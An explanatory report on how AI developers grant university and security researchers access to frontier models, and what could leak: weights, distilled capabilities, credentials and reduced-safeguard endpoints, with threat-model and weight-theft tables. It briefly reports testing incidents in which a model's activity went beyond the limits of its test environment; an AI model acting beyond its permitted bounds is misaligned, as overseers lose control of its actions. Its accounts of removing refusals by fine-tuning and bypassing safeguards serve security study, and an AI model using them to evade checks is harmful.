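# University researcher access programs and the security of frontier AI models

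## What researcher access programs are and what can leak from them

A researcher access program gives outside researchers cheaper, earlier or deeper access to an AI developer's models than ordinary customers have. These developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Many programs only provide free credits. Some let approved people retrain a model, examine its internal workings or test it with its safety filters off, and in a few past cases researchers could download the whole model.

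Researchers ask for special access because ordinary access limits their work. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) conducted twelve interviews with AI researchers and found that some had abandoned whole lines of work because they lacked a suitable model. Developers hesitate because what they give one person may reach others. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists security risk to the developer as one of three principal risks of giving outsiders access. Leakage here means that weights, capabilities or protected information reach people the grant did not cover, by intent or by accident. Leakage is also diversion when an authorized recipient passes on what was granted or uses it outside the agreed terms.

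### The model and the ways to reach it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine those calculations. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 high-end graphics processors, with at least 35 manual restarts for hardware failures in two months. The resulting weights are stored in files that total about 350 gigabytes at two bytes a weight, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, change it or give it away without the developer knowing.

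Most people never handle the model's files. They use a system, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes from the model: it includes the model plus a user interface, filters and anything else the developer adds around it. Researchers usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They send a prompt to the developer's server and receive an answer, while the weights stay where they are. The server uses a secret string called an API key to identify who is asking and whom to bill.

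Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, but developers can offer it as a service on their own machines, so that customers direct the training without receiving the new weights. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. These include training the model to refuse and using classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen prompts and answers. A developer can give approved users a reduced-safeguard endpoint, which is a connection to a model with some of these measures removed. One version provides a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse.

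### Three depths of access

Black-box access lets a researcher only send inputs and study outputs, but that is enough for a lot of research. Cornell University, an early partner of OpenAI's, used it to study how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, which required only the model's text. Bucknall and Trager compared published papers and found that most tests of what a model can do also need only black-box access. Most third-party evaluations today use this level of access too, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

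Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, or permission to fine-tune it. If researchers suspect that a model has learned something dangerous but declines to show it, they can fine-tune the refusals away and test it again. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning counts as grey-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, say it requires white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box and reserve "white-box" for access that also lets researchers change the formula that scores the model during training. The newer grouping better fits the fine-tuning services that developers run on their own servers.

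White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for a given input) and gradients (the directions in which training would push each weight). Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers, needs this level of access. In a typical experiment, a researcher overwrites some activations partway through a computation and checks whether the answer changes, which helps locate the part of the network that holds a particular fact.

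Researchers don't strictly need their own copy of the weights for any of this. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, where the researcher can run any procedure on the model's internals through an interface but cannot copy the weights. In their table of techniques, this level allows every form of attack, interpretability work and fine-tuning that full white-box access does. A service called NDIF already works roughly this way for models whose weights are public. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), researchers write their experiment as a graph of interventions and send it to shared remote machines. NDIF shows that this research can be done remotely, but because the weights are already public, it is little evidence of how well such a service would resist theft.

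Depth of access is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Charnock and colleagues class access to the helpful-only model as black-box because the user sees only text. Someone planning a cyberattack would get more from that text than from a table of probabilities, which requires deeper access.

### From shared copies to accounts

OpenAI ran an early program of this kind in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a text generator that came in four sizes, and published only the smallest because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news and impersonation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the agreements OpenAI then made with Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Each partner got the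 model, a secure interface to it, or both, for research, and could not give the model to third parties. The partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submission, and OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

The Middlebury group then built something close to what OpenAI had feared. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts to see whether the model would turn out coherent propaganda. That was the point of the exercise, and it left the group holding models more sensitive than the one it had received. (The agreement covered this case: partners could not publish derivative works without permission.)

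No leak from any of the four partners is known, which is encouraging but weak evidence. They had something to protect for nine months at most, until OpenAI published the largest version that November. Outsiders also did not need a leak, because students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had rebuilt GPT-2 on their own, and one of the two efforts led to the publication of a similar model.

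Meta went further in May 2022. It released the smaller OPT models, with up to 66 billion weights, to anyone, and offered full research access to OPT-175B on request to people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Zhang and colleagues argued that researchers could not study large models properly if they could reach them only through an API. Nothing is known to have leaked from this release either. The access terms do little to explain this, though, because Meta used nearly the same terms for its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the weights were online about a week after it began taking requests (Brammer, 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*).

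*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) had already argued against handing out copies of models. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Shevlane argues that developers who control only the file cannot allow good uses while preventing harmful ones by withholding part of it. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. A developer who has shared a file also cannot take it back when a danger comes to light, or stop the recipient from sharing it again. Shevlane proposes instead that developers let people use the model within set limits, without giving them the file. The developer can then monitor how people use the model, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw features that cause problems.

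One objection is that this lets the developer decide who may examine its product. Shevlane replied that regulators or other outside bodies could make that decision. To address the worry about research itself, Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would give sufficiently trusted researchers access to fine-tuning, output probabilities and stable model versions.

The programs of 2025 and 2026 follow the arm's-length model, mostly in its simplest form. A university that joins a program in 2026 generally receives a login, whereas in 2019 it might have received the model itself. OpenAI reopened applications for subsidized API credits in February 2025. Anthropic gives free credits for safety research but does not provide nonpublic or experimental models through that program. Its separate *AI for Science Program* gives credits for scientific projects, especially in biology. *After the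 Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs open to academics on 19 September 2026. Six awarded credits, two awarded seats (user accounts on a team plan), one awarded computing time, and Anthropic's verification program for life scientists awarded a mixture. Anthropic alone had announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for research groups.

### What can leak

The most serious leak is a copy of the weights, because whoever obtains it can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything, and the developer cannot shut that copy off. But researchers can leak only files they can copy, and credits and seats do not let them copy the weights.

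A model's abilities can leak through its outputs alone. In distillation, someone collects a strong model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, which then picks up part of the skill. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues, who cite the case, classify both distillation and stealing weights as model theft. The two are better treated separately, because protecting the weights does not stop a customer from collecting answers. Distillation also doesn't require a research grant, since an ordinary paid account gives the same kind of output.

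A reduced-safeguard endpoint leaks when someone without approval uses it. An approved user could share the connection, or a colleague could sit down at the wrong terminal. Charnock and colleagues also consider diversion by a single person, in which an approved evaluator uses a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. Security therefore depends heavily on who is responsible for the people given access. On one plan Lavinda studied, a verified professor can add lab members. By Lavinda's count, between five and seven of the ten programs did not state who is liable for use and for added participants. This omission is an administrative gap for ordinary seats, but would be a security gap on an endpoint with its filters off.

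Credentials are keys, passwords and login tokens, and anyone who steals one can get into whatever it opens. Hurel and colleagues give an example from business software. In 2025, thieves stole the tokens of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce databases, and used them to take large volumes of customer data. Hurel and colleagues also warn about access that stays open after the authorized period ends. People leave universities often, and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* has an entry on researchers who change institutions. The program's credits belong to an account.

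Confidential findings can leak to people who have no access to the model. A team that has spent weeks attacking a model's classifiers knows which tricks defeat them, and until the developer fixes the weakness, anyone who sees the team's draft paper or shared folder could learn enough to use those tricks. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

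### The comparison with university laboratories

Universities have long held things they may not freely pass on. Export-controlled technology is equipment, designs or know-how that a government restricts for security reasons. Under US law, even showing it to a foreign colleague on campus can count as an export, although research meant for open publication is generally exempt. Select agents are pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium, that US laboratories may hold only if they register with the federal government. Restricted datasets, such as patient records or genomes, come with a signed agreement about who may see them and for what purpose. Model weights most resemble these datasets, since a thief can copy either and leave the original in place, while an API account is more like remote time on someone else's instrument.

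The suspicion that universities would leak AI access rests on four features of academic life. Academics make their careers by publishing, which puts confidential findings at risk. Students and postdoctoral researchers leave every few years, which puts credentials at risk. Individual laboratories often run their own computers without oversight from a central security office, which can expose keys, and also model weights if a developer has handed them over. Teams draw members from many countries, which matters most under export law because nationality can decide whether a disclosure is legal, but is not evidence that a particular person will pass anything on.

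It is a hypothesis that, given the same kind of access, a university is more likely to leak it than a company, a contractor or the developer's own staff. Whether the access can leak at all is a separate question, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on the other. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) leans the opposite way and treats universities as trusted gatekeepers, which would approve their own researchers and answer for any misuse of their API keys. The cases that Hurel and colleagues collected to illustrate their risk categories do not single out universities either. Only the LLaMA leak began with a release to researchers. The other cases include a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing centers, and a contractor that left guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models in an open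 folder.

There are few records of how universities handle an award once it arrives. Lavinda documented one case as the professor involved. The university required review of even free AI tools, so Lavinda asked for permission to use a 25-seat workspace with public or unrestricted data. Lavinda received an automatic ticket number but had no answer 18 days later. The delay was not itself a leak, and the case could support either side, because the university had a rule and the researcher followed it, but nobody could say who was in charge of the decision.

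Leak rates will also be hard to measure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how different forms of access affect the risk of model theft as an unanswered research question. Comparing universities with companies would require the number of leaks and the number of people who had access but leaked nothing, but seven of the ten programs in Lavinda's survey reported no measure of use.

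## What AI companies' published policies grant and require

In late 2026 a university researcher could apply to two kinds of program at OpenAI or Anthropic. The academic programs make ordinary products free or cheaper, and the companies check applicants lightly. The programs for security specialists, and more recently for life scientists, relax a model's safeguards or give access to models that the public cannot use, and the companies require much more of participants. These stricter programs mainly serve companies, but an academic who joins one could leak something that an ordinary customer cannot buy.

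### Credits and seats for academics

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits, which researchers can spend within 12 months on any publicly available model. Applicants must be currently affiliated with a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and confirms that the applicant and the institution are legitimate. In its *Researcher Access Program application*, OpenAI invites research on topics that include ways to misuse the API and "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Researchers who study these topics must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. If OpenAI suspends an account over safety research, the researcher can appeal.

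OpenAI's larger program provides subscriptions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the company launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers in July 2026 and planned to reach 100,000 scientists, starting with 10,000. Within two weeks, OpenAI had put new applicants on a waitlist. A University of Oklahoma memo to staff, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), says the first wave drew more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats, or as many as five per application. For the November round, the terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* allow up to three seats, one for the approved researcher and up to two for collaborators. Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers who have published in one of seven broad fields in the past three years. Those approved receive Plus seats, an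 ordinary paid subscription.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives researchers API credits for work on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). In 2024, Anthropic asked alignment researchers who wanted API access to send an email with their institution, role, a research plan of two or three sentences, and links to their profiles and earlier work. This check is reasonable for a model anyone can buy but would be weak for more sensitive access.

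Anthropic's AI for Science program now offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, while an older help page gave a limit of $20,000. The company assesses whether a proposed project could speed up harmful biology, a check that OpenAI does not list for its own credits. Anthropic's newer team plan for scientists provides standard seats free for a year, and premium seats with five times the usage limits for $15 a month.

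Anthropic's official rules for AI for Science, updated on 25 August 2026, exclude legal residents of nine countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and of three Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine. They also exclude anyone whom US export controls or other laws bar from taking part. The country list is based on residence, not citizenship, so it does not exclude a Chinese student who is a legal resident of the United States. A US government directive in June 2026 was instead based on nationality and led Anthropic to take two new models offline, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

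OpenAI's GPT-2 agreements gave it an early look at manuscripts, unlike either company's academic terms. OpenAI refers applicants to its general sharing and publication policy. Anthropic's rules for science credits don't require review before publication, but recipients must take part in surveys and interviews about their work, and Anthropic may publish anonymized findings from them. Applicants who work for a university must also confirm that it has given every necessary consent, but Anthropic does not require the university itself to sign anything or meet a security standard.

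Google and Microsoft have also subsidized academic use of models that stay on company servers. Google's Gemini Academic Program has offered API credits and higher usage limits. Microsoft began its Accelerating Foundation Models Research program in 2023 and gave academics credits on Azure, its cloud service. After the LLaMA leak, Meta instead published the weights of later Llama models for anyone who accepted its license, so academics have no special access to divert.

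### Weights and unreleased models

None of the OpenAI and Anthropic programs described here gives academics the weights of a closed frontier model. A university could still hold such weights under a contract that neither company has announced. The main thing to steal from the academic programs is a login, and a stolen login for a free seat gives the thief free use of a product sold to the public.

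Anthropic reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which are separate from its AI for Science program. The program's credits do not cover fine-tuning either. Anthropic has offered fine-tuning in a preview on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, but not through its own API.

Outside testers can get much more access. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some outside cybersecurity evaluations use special configurations with lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Two of its testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the limits of the test. These incidents happened because the test environment failed to contain the model, not because people with access passed anything on, so they are a different reason to care about a host's security.

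The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta declined. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, the models' written reasoning where it exists, and the versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Models similar to, or safer than, ones already shown to be safe are exempt. Developers can provide access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights, so the Code does not oblige them to send anyone a copy.

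The Code also contains terms that the academic programs lack. External evaluators who contribute to a developer's own risk assessment must have suitable information security. Signatories may not retaliate against independent evaluators who test in good faith, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A university laboratory could qualify as an evaluator, but would have to apply under criteria each developer writes.

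Academic programs come closest to controlled material in biology. Anthropic's Fable models, which it presented as a safer version of its Mythos models, block professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in biology and chemistry must use its Opus models for now. Anthropic is working with the US government on a separate program that will let life sciences professionals use Mythos-class models for research, and it has enrolled the first participants. A participant's login would be worth stealing because a thief could not buy the same access.

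### Programs for companies and security specialists

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would limit its Mythos Preview model to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's hacking abilities. It was the first AI company to take this approach with a new model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The program, Project Glasswing, lets its members use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic added 150 organizations in 15 countries, which brought the total to about 200. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new members worked in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, and that some were nonprofits producing widely used code. Anthropic declined to name them. A university group that maintains such code might fit the description, but the company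 chooses the members. (Its selectiveness did not keep everyone else out, because people without approval reportedly used Mythos Preview too.)

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is easier for an academic to join. It began as a pilot in February 2026 and now governs access to Daybreak, the company's set of cybersecurity models and tools. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies among the first members, about half of them banks and other financial firms and the rest technology and security firms. The US and British government institutes that test AI models also received access. OpenAI named no university, but it invited teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software to apply for a separate $10 million fund of API credits. Some academic groups have such a record.

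In August 2026, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its cybersecurity research program, into two tiers. Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as scanning one's own code and analyzing malicious files, and Red is for riskier tasks, such as showing that a flaw can be exploited. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that in an OpenAI test, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests, the Blue version 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red, 95%.

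Blue probably did so little on this test because the model's trained refusals were still in place. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* described that tier as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level guardrails, but removing those filters does not remove the trained refusals. In August, an attacker would have gotten a great deal of help with these advanced requests from a leaked Red account but little from a leaked Blue one. OpenAI has since changed the models in both tiers, so the exact percentages are out of date.

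Individuals can apply for Blue if they have a paid plan and prove who they are. Biometric Update reported that the proof involves a government ID and further identity checks through a company called Persona, as well as signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Users must also sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device holding a secret that can't be copied off it, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. OpenAI set a September deadline for existing users to add a key and later moved it to 1 October.

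An academic may have trouble meeting these conditions with a university account. The key requirement depends on a setting called Advanced Account Security, which is unavailable for accounts that an organization manages and for those at an email domain that an organization has claimed with OpenAI. A professor whose university has claimed its domain would have to use a personal account or persuade the university to apply as an organization. A personal account protects the login well, but the university cannot see the account and has no part in the arrangement.

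OpenAI addresses its instructions for Red to organizations. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a check of the applicant's business, followed by an internal review by OpenAI. Organizations with Red must enforce single sign-on, so that members log in through their employer's central account system. GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted of the models, needs separate approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

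Access to Astra, a still more capable general model, varies within one program. By early August OpenAI had delayed Astra's release because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. Astra was the first model the company had placed at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September OpenAI said it would release Astra soon but limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By November, Blue members could use Astra only with its standard safeguards, while Red members could use it with fewer refusals.

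The table lists the main terms. A dash means that the program's announcement, rules and help articles contain no specific term, although the company's general terms of service may cover the point.

| | Anthropic: AI for Science credits | Anthropic: team plan for scientists | OpenAI: Researcher Access Program | OpenAI: ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | OpenAI: Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
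| Who qualifies | Researchers at research institutions | Lead scientists at academic or nonprofit institutions | Researchers at universities, research organizations and nonprofits | Faculty and postdocs with recent papers in seven fields | Security practitioners and organizations |
| Models | Public models; Opus only for biology and chemistry | Same | Any public model | Models in a Plus subscription | Blue: GPT-6 Sol and Luna with fewer refusals. Red: also Astra and special cyber models |
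| Depth | Inputs and outputs; no fine-tuning | Inputs and outputs | API access to public models | Inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs, with reduced safeguards |
| Identity and affiliation | Credentials, affiliation and biosecurity review | Lead scientist verified | Applicant and institution confirmed | Institutional email | Government ID for individuals; business check for organizations |
| Nationality or location | Residents of listed countries and regions excluded | – | Countries where the API is available | Supported countries | Unavailable in some regions |
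| Security at the host | Consent only | – | – | – | Single sign-on for Red; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Monitoring | Usual enforcement of usage policy | – | Usual usage policies | OpenAI may study use | Automated checks for misuse |
| Publication | No advance review; interviews required | – | General publication policy | – | – |
| Ending access | Company may disqualify applicants or cancel the program | Offer lasts one year | Suspension with appeal; credits expire after a year | Seats expire after up to a year | Individuals lose access if the plan or security key lapses |

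OpenAI's security requirements for hosts are strictest where it removes the most safeguards. This is sensible, and it weakens the idea that universities are getting dangerous access without having to secure it. The four academic programs set no security requirements for host universities, but they also give them little that needs protecting.

### Who checks the members of a laboratory

Anthropic's team plan for scientists requires a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, to fill in a form proving that they hold that post at an academic or nonprofit institution. Anthropic then tells the investigator, "you can add the researchers in your lab to your plan". The company's announcement mentions no check on the people added and no duty to remove them when they leave.

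Anthropic's science credits work in much the same way. The company advises a large research group to open one shared account. The head of the group can share out the credits, add and remove collaborators, monitor use and make sure people follow the company's policies. This makes a professor responsible for security work, usually without any training in it. The professor also gains nothing visible from removing students who have left, whereas adding one helps the laboratory at once, so forgotten accounts are likely even in a laboratory where everyone is honest.

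Anthropic does have one way to reach the other members. When it selects a team to receive credits, it may, but does not have to, require each person associated with the team to sign an affidavit that they comply with the rules. A student who joins three months later would not have signed one.

OpenAI places a small check on collaborators who use its academic seats by requiring the approved researcher to invite each one at an email address from an academic institution. The address shows that a university once gave the person an account, but not what they work on, and it may keep working after they leave. Collaborators can also belong to a different university from the researcher who invites them, so neither university necessarily knows who is on the team. The best protection is that every seat under an award expires on the same day, after at most 12 months, even for collaborators who join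 late.

OpenAI ties Researcher Access Program credits to the account and institution named in the application, so researchers who change universities cannot take their credits with them and have to apply again. This rule determines who may use the credits, but whoever runs the old account still has to delete any API key that a former student saved on a laptop.

OpenAI also lets a university's IT staff manage and assign the academic seats and send the invitations. A university is better placed than a professor to know who has left, because it runs the payroll and the student register, but this only helps if those records are used to control access to the seats. Single sign-on does this automatically, because people can no longer log in once the university closes their central accounts. OpenAI requires single sign-on for Red but does not include that requirement in its published terms for the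 academic seats.

Companies give out access in a similar way. An organization with Daybreak confirms its approved users with OpenAI, and the owner of its workspace then switches on their access. OpenAI may check the organization instead of verifying each user's identity. An engineer at an approved bank could therefore face less personal scrutiny from OpenAI than a lone academic who applies for Blue. The bank probably knows more about its engineer than a professor knows about a visiting student, but in both cases OpenAI relies on the host to do the checks, and this delegation creates the weakness.

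API keys make delegation even riskier because a key belongs to a project, not a person. OpenAI limits this risk for GPT-6 Cyber with a list of approved IP addresses, so a key stolen by an outsider works only from an address on the list. However, on a campus where many laboratories share the same outgoing addresses, the list might not stop someone in another laboratory from using the key.

This matters little for an ordinary Claude or ChatGPT seat, because a former student who still has access is only using, at the company's expense, a product that anyone can buy. It would matter far more if Anthropic let verified biologists add laboratory members to the program for Mythos-class models on the terms of the team plan, because someone Anthropic had never checked could then have dangerous access.

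### How OpenAI withdrew access in August 2026

On 19 August 2026, several users reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had lost Daybreak Blue overnight. One had passed verification eight days earlier, another had access for only one day, and a third had used the program for more than a month. They reported no warning, and said their accounts prompted them to start verification again.

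OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users". It said they would have to verify themselves again and that it had emailed them instructions. Several users then could not do so. Some got an error before they could begin. Others completed the identity check but were rejected, and the system blocked further attempts after the third. The user who had been in the program for more than a month gave a fuller account in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). Support staff confirmed that OpenAI was at fault and advised the user to reapply. When the new application failed, the staff said they could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result.

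In a help article that month, OpenAI said it had corrected an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It wrote, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption," and stated that verification did not allow retries or appeals. This could mean that the faulty process had approved people it should have rejected, or that the correction removed valid approvals by mistake. The company has not said which. In the first case, people who had not properly qualified would have used a reduced-safeguard service for up to several weeks before OpenAI corrected its mistake. In the second, OpenAI would have shut out legitimate users and then turned some of them away.

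OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts, and only people with complaints posted. They did not say whether they worked at universities, and OpenAI did not accuse them of misuse. The episode is still good evidence that a developer can end access to a hosted model within a day and without the user's cooperation, which Meta could not do once the LLaMA weights were online. It also shows that this power can hurt a researcher in the middle of a project. By November, OpenAI had softened its rules slightly to let people who failed the check try again if the system offered another attempt, but support staff still could not override a decision.

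Faults of this kind are easier to see from outside than ordinary enforcement, because people complain when they lose access but not when a company fails to notice a shared login. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids members to share or sell their access but does not specify whether or how often OpenAI checks for violations. Anthropic acts when an account's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds" but does not give the thresholds. Its rules for science credits let it disqualify an applicant at its sole discretion, and contain no record of how often it has done so.

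OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its form for organizations, that its identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that it also relies on other safeguards. OpenAI also lets some members use the models in products and services for their own customers. The partner program for this, described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), includes security companies and consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and KPMG. Access to the model stays with the partner, and the safeguards "can include" identity checks, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. A partner's customers may outnumber the members of any laboratory, and OpenAI depends on the partner to monitor them.

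## What threat models and experiments say could leak

Company terms show who may use a model, but not how much could leak through that use. Researchers have estimated this with threat models, in which experts list the ways an attacker could succeed and judge how feasible each is, and with experiments on real models. The experiments give firm numbers, but only for how much of a model someone can recover from its answers. Threat models cover many more kinds of access, though they rest largely on opinion.

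### Risks by type of access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the paper draws on 39 experts from AI companies, testing organizations, government and civil society. Google, which decides how much access to give to its own models, supported the project, but the paper does not necessarily represent its views.

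The result is a matrix that rates most combinations of access type and risk as high, medium or low. The access types range from sending prompts to controlling the computers that run the model. (The paper's summary counts six types and its main text seven, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.) The matrix covers seven risks, plus "weaponization", a possible outcome of the others. The table gives the ratings for four types of access, with a dash where the matrix has no rating.

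| Risk | What would happen | Sending prompts | Reading internals | Changing internals | Seeing evaluation results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | Low | Medium | – | Medium |
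| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, which affects everyone who uses it | – | – | High | Low |
| Safeguard bypass | Someone gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Weaponization | Someone uses the model's abilities to do real harm | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information gets out by mistake | Low | High | Medium | High |
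| Credential compromise | An attacker gets in with an approved person's login | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the approved period and someone exploits it | Medium | – | High | – |

The ratings describe how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker, not how often leaks occur. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without the access. Medium means the access helps but is not the main route, and low means it contributes only indirectly.

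In the matrix, sending prompts has a medium rating for model theft, because of distillation, and a high rating for safeguard bypass, because jailbreaking a model requires sending it prompts. But every paying customer can send prompts, so the high rating is not a reason to refuse a professor free credits. Endpoints with reduced safeguards would add more risk, and the matrix has no separate row for them.

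Read access to a model's internals is rated high for theft risk because a person who can read all the weights may be able to copy them. It is also rated high for accidental exposure, such as a weights file becoming public through misconfigured cloud storage. But the same row covers researchers who see only a few selected activations through a remote service. The high ratings are probably too pessimistic for them, because they have no weights file to expose.

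The high rating for exposure of evaluation results applies better to universities, because a group that tests a model keeps its findings on its own computers, whatever kind of access it had. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, which is partly why permission to change internals has the most high ratings of any row.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. AI companies disclose few incidents, so it is hard to tell which risks have already led to harm. Their examples of the risks mostly come from settings other than third-party testing. They propose to correct the ratings with real data as more evaluations take place. Even then, the matrix would only help assess whether a kind of access can leak. It gives the same rating to a university, a testing company and a lone researcher,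 so it cannot show which of them is most likely to leak.

### How attackers could steal the weights

The worst case is theft of a model's weights, which the US research organization RAND studied in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. The experts judged how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. RAND then described five security levels, each of which should stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

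| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Example of a protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Logs of who used sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers only, never on local devices |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying |
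| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. A graduate student with permission to use the weights would count as an insider, as would an engineer at the developer. RAND put both in the same class as criminal gangs because defending against them takes a similar investment.

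RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can access them. Some experts argued that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. As a compromise, RAND suggested restricting what people can do with the weights, so that they can work on a model without being able to take its weights.

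The advice about copies is the strongest argument in these threat models against giving weights to universities. However well a developer guards its main copy, a thief can steal a less secure one. RAND names research as a source of such copies. A team may keep one that the security staff do not know about, or a researcher may forget to delete a temporary copy. Giving weights to a university would add at least one copy that the developer's security team could not fully control.

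However, this argument applies to any outside host, and developers have had the same problem internally. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an OpenAI statement from October 2023 that it shared the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, and that third parties got access to its most capable models through an API. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. This is one person's remark, without figures, but a laptop would fail RAND's second level at an AI company just as it would at a university.

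### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for that level. It gives developers a more detailed target but doesn't show that any of them has met it.

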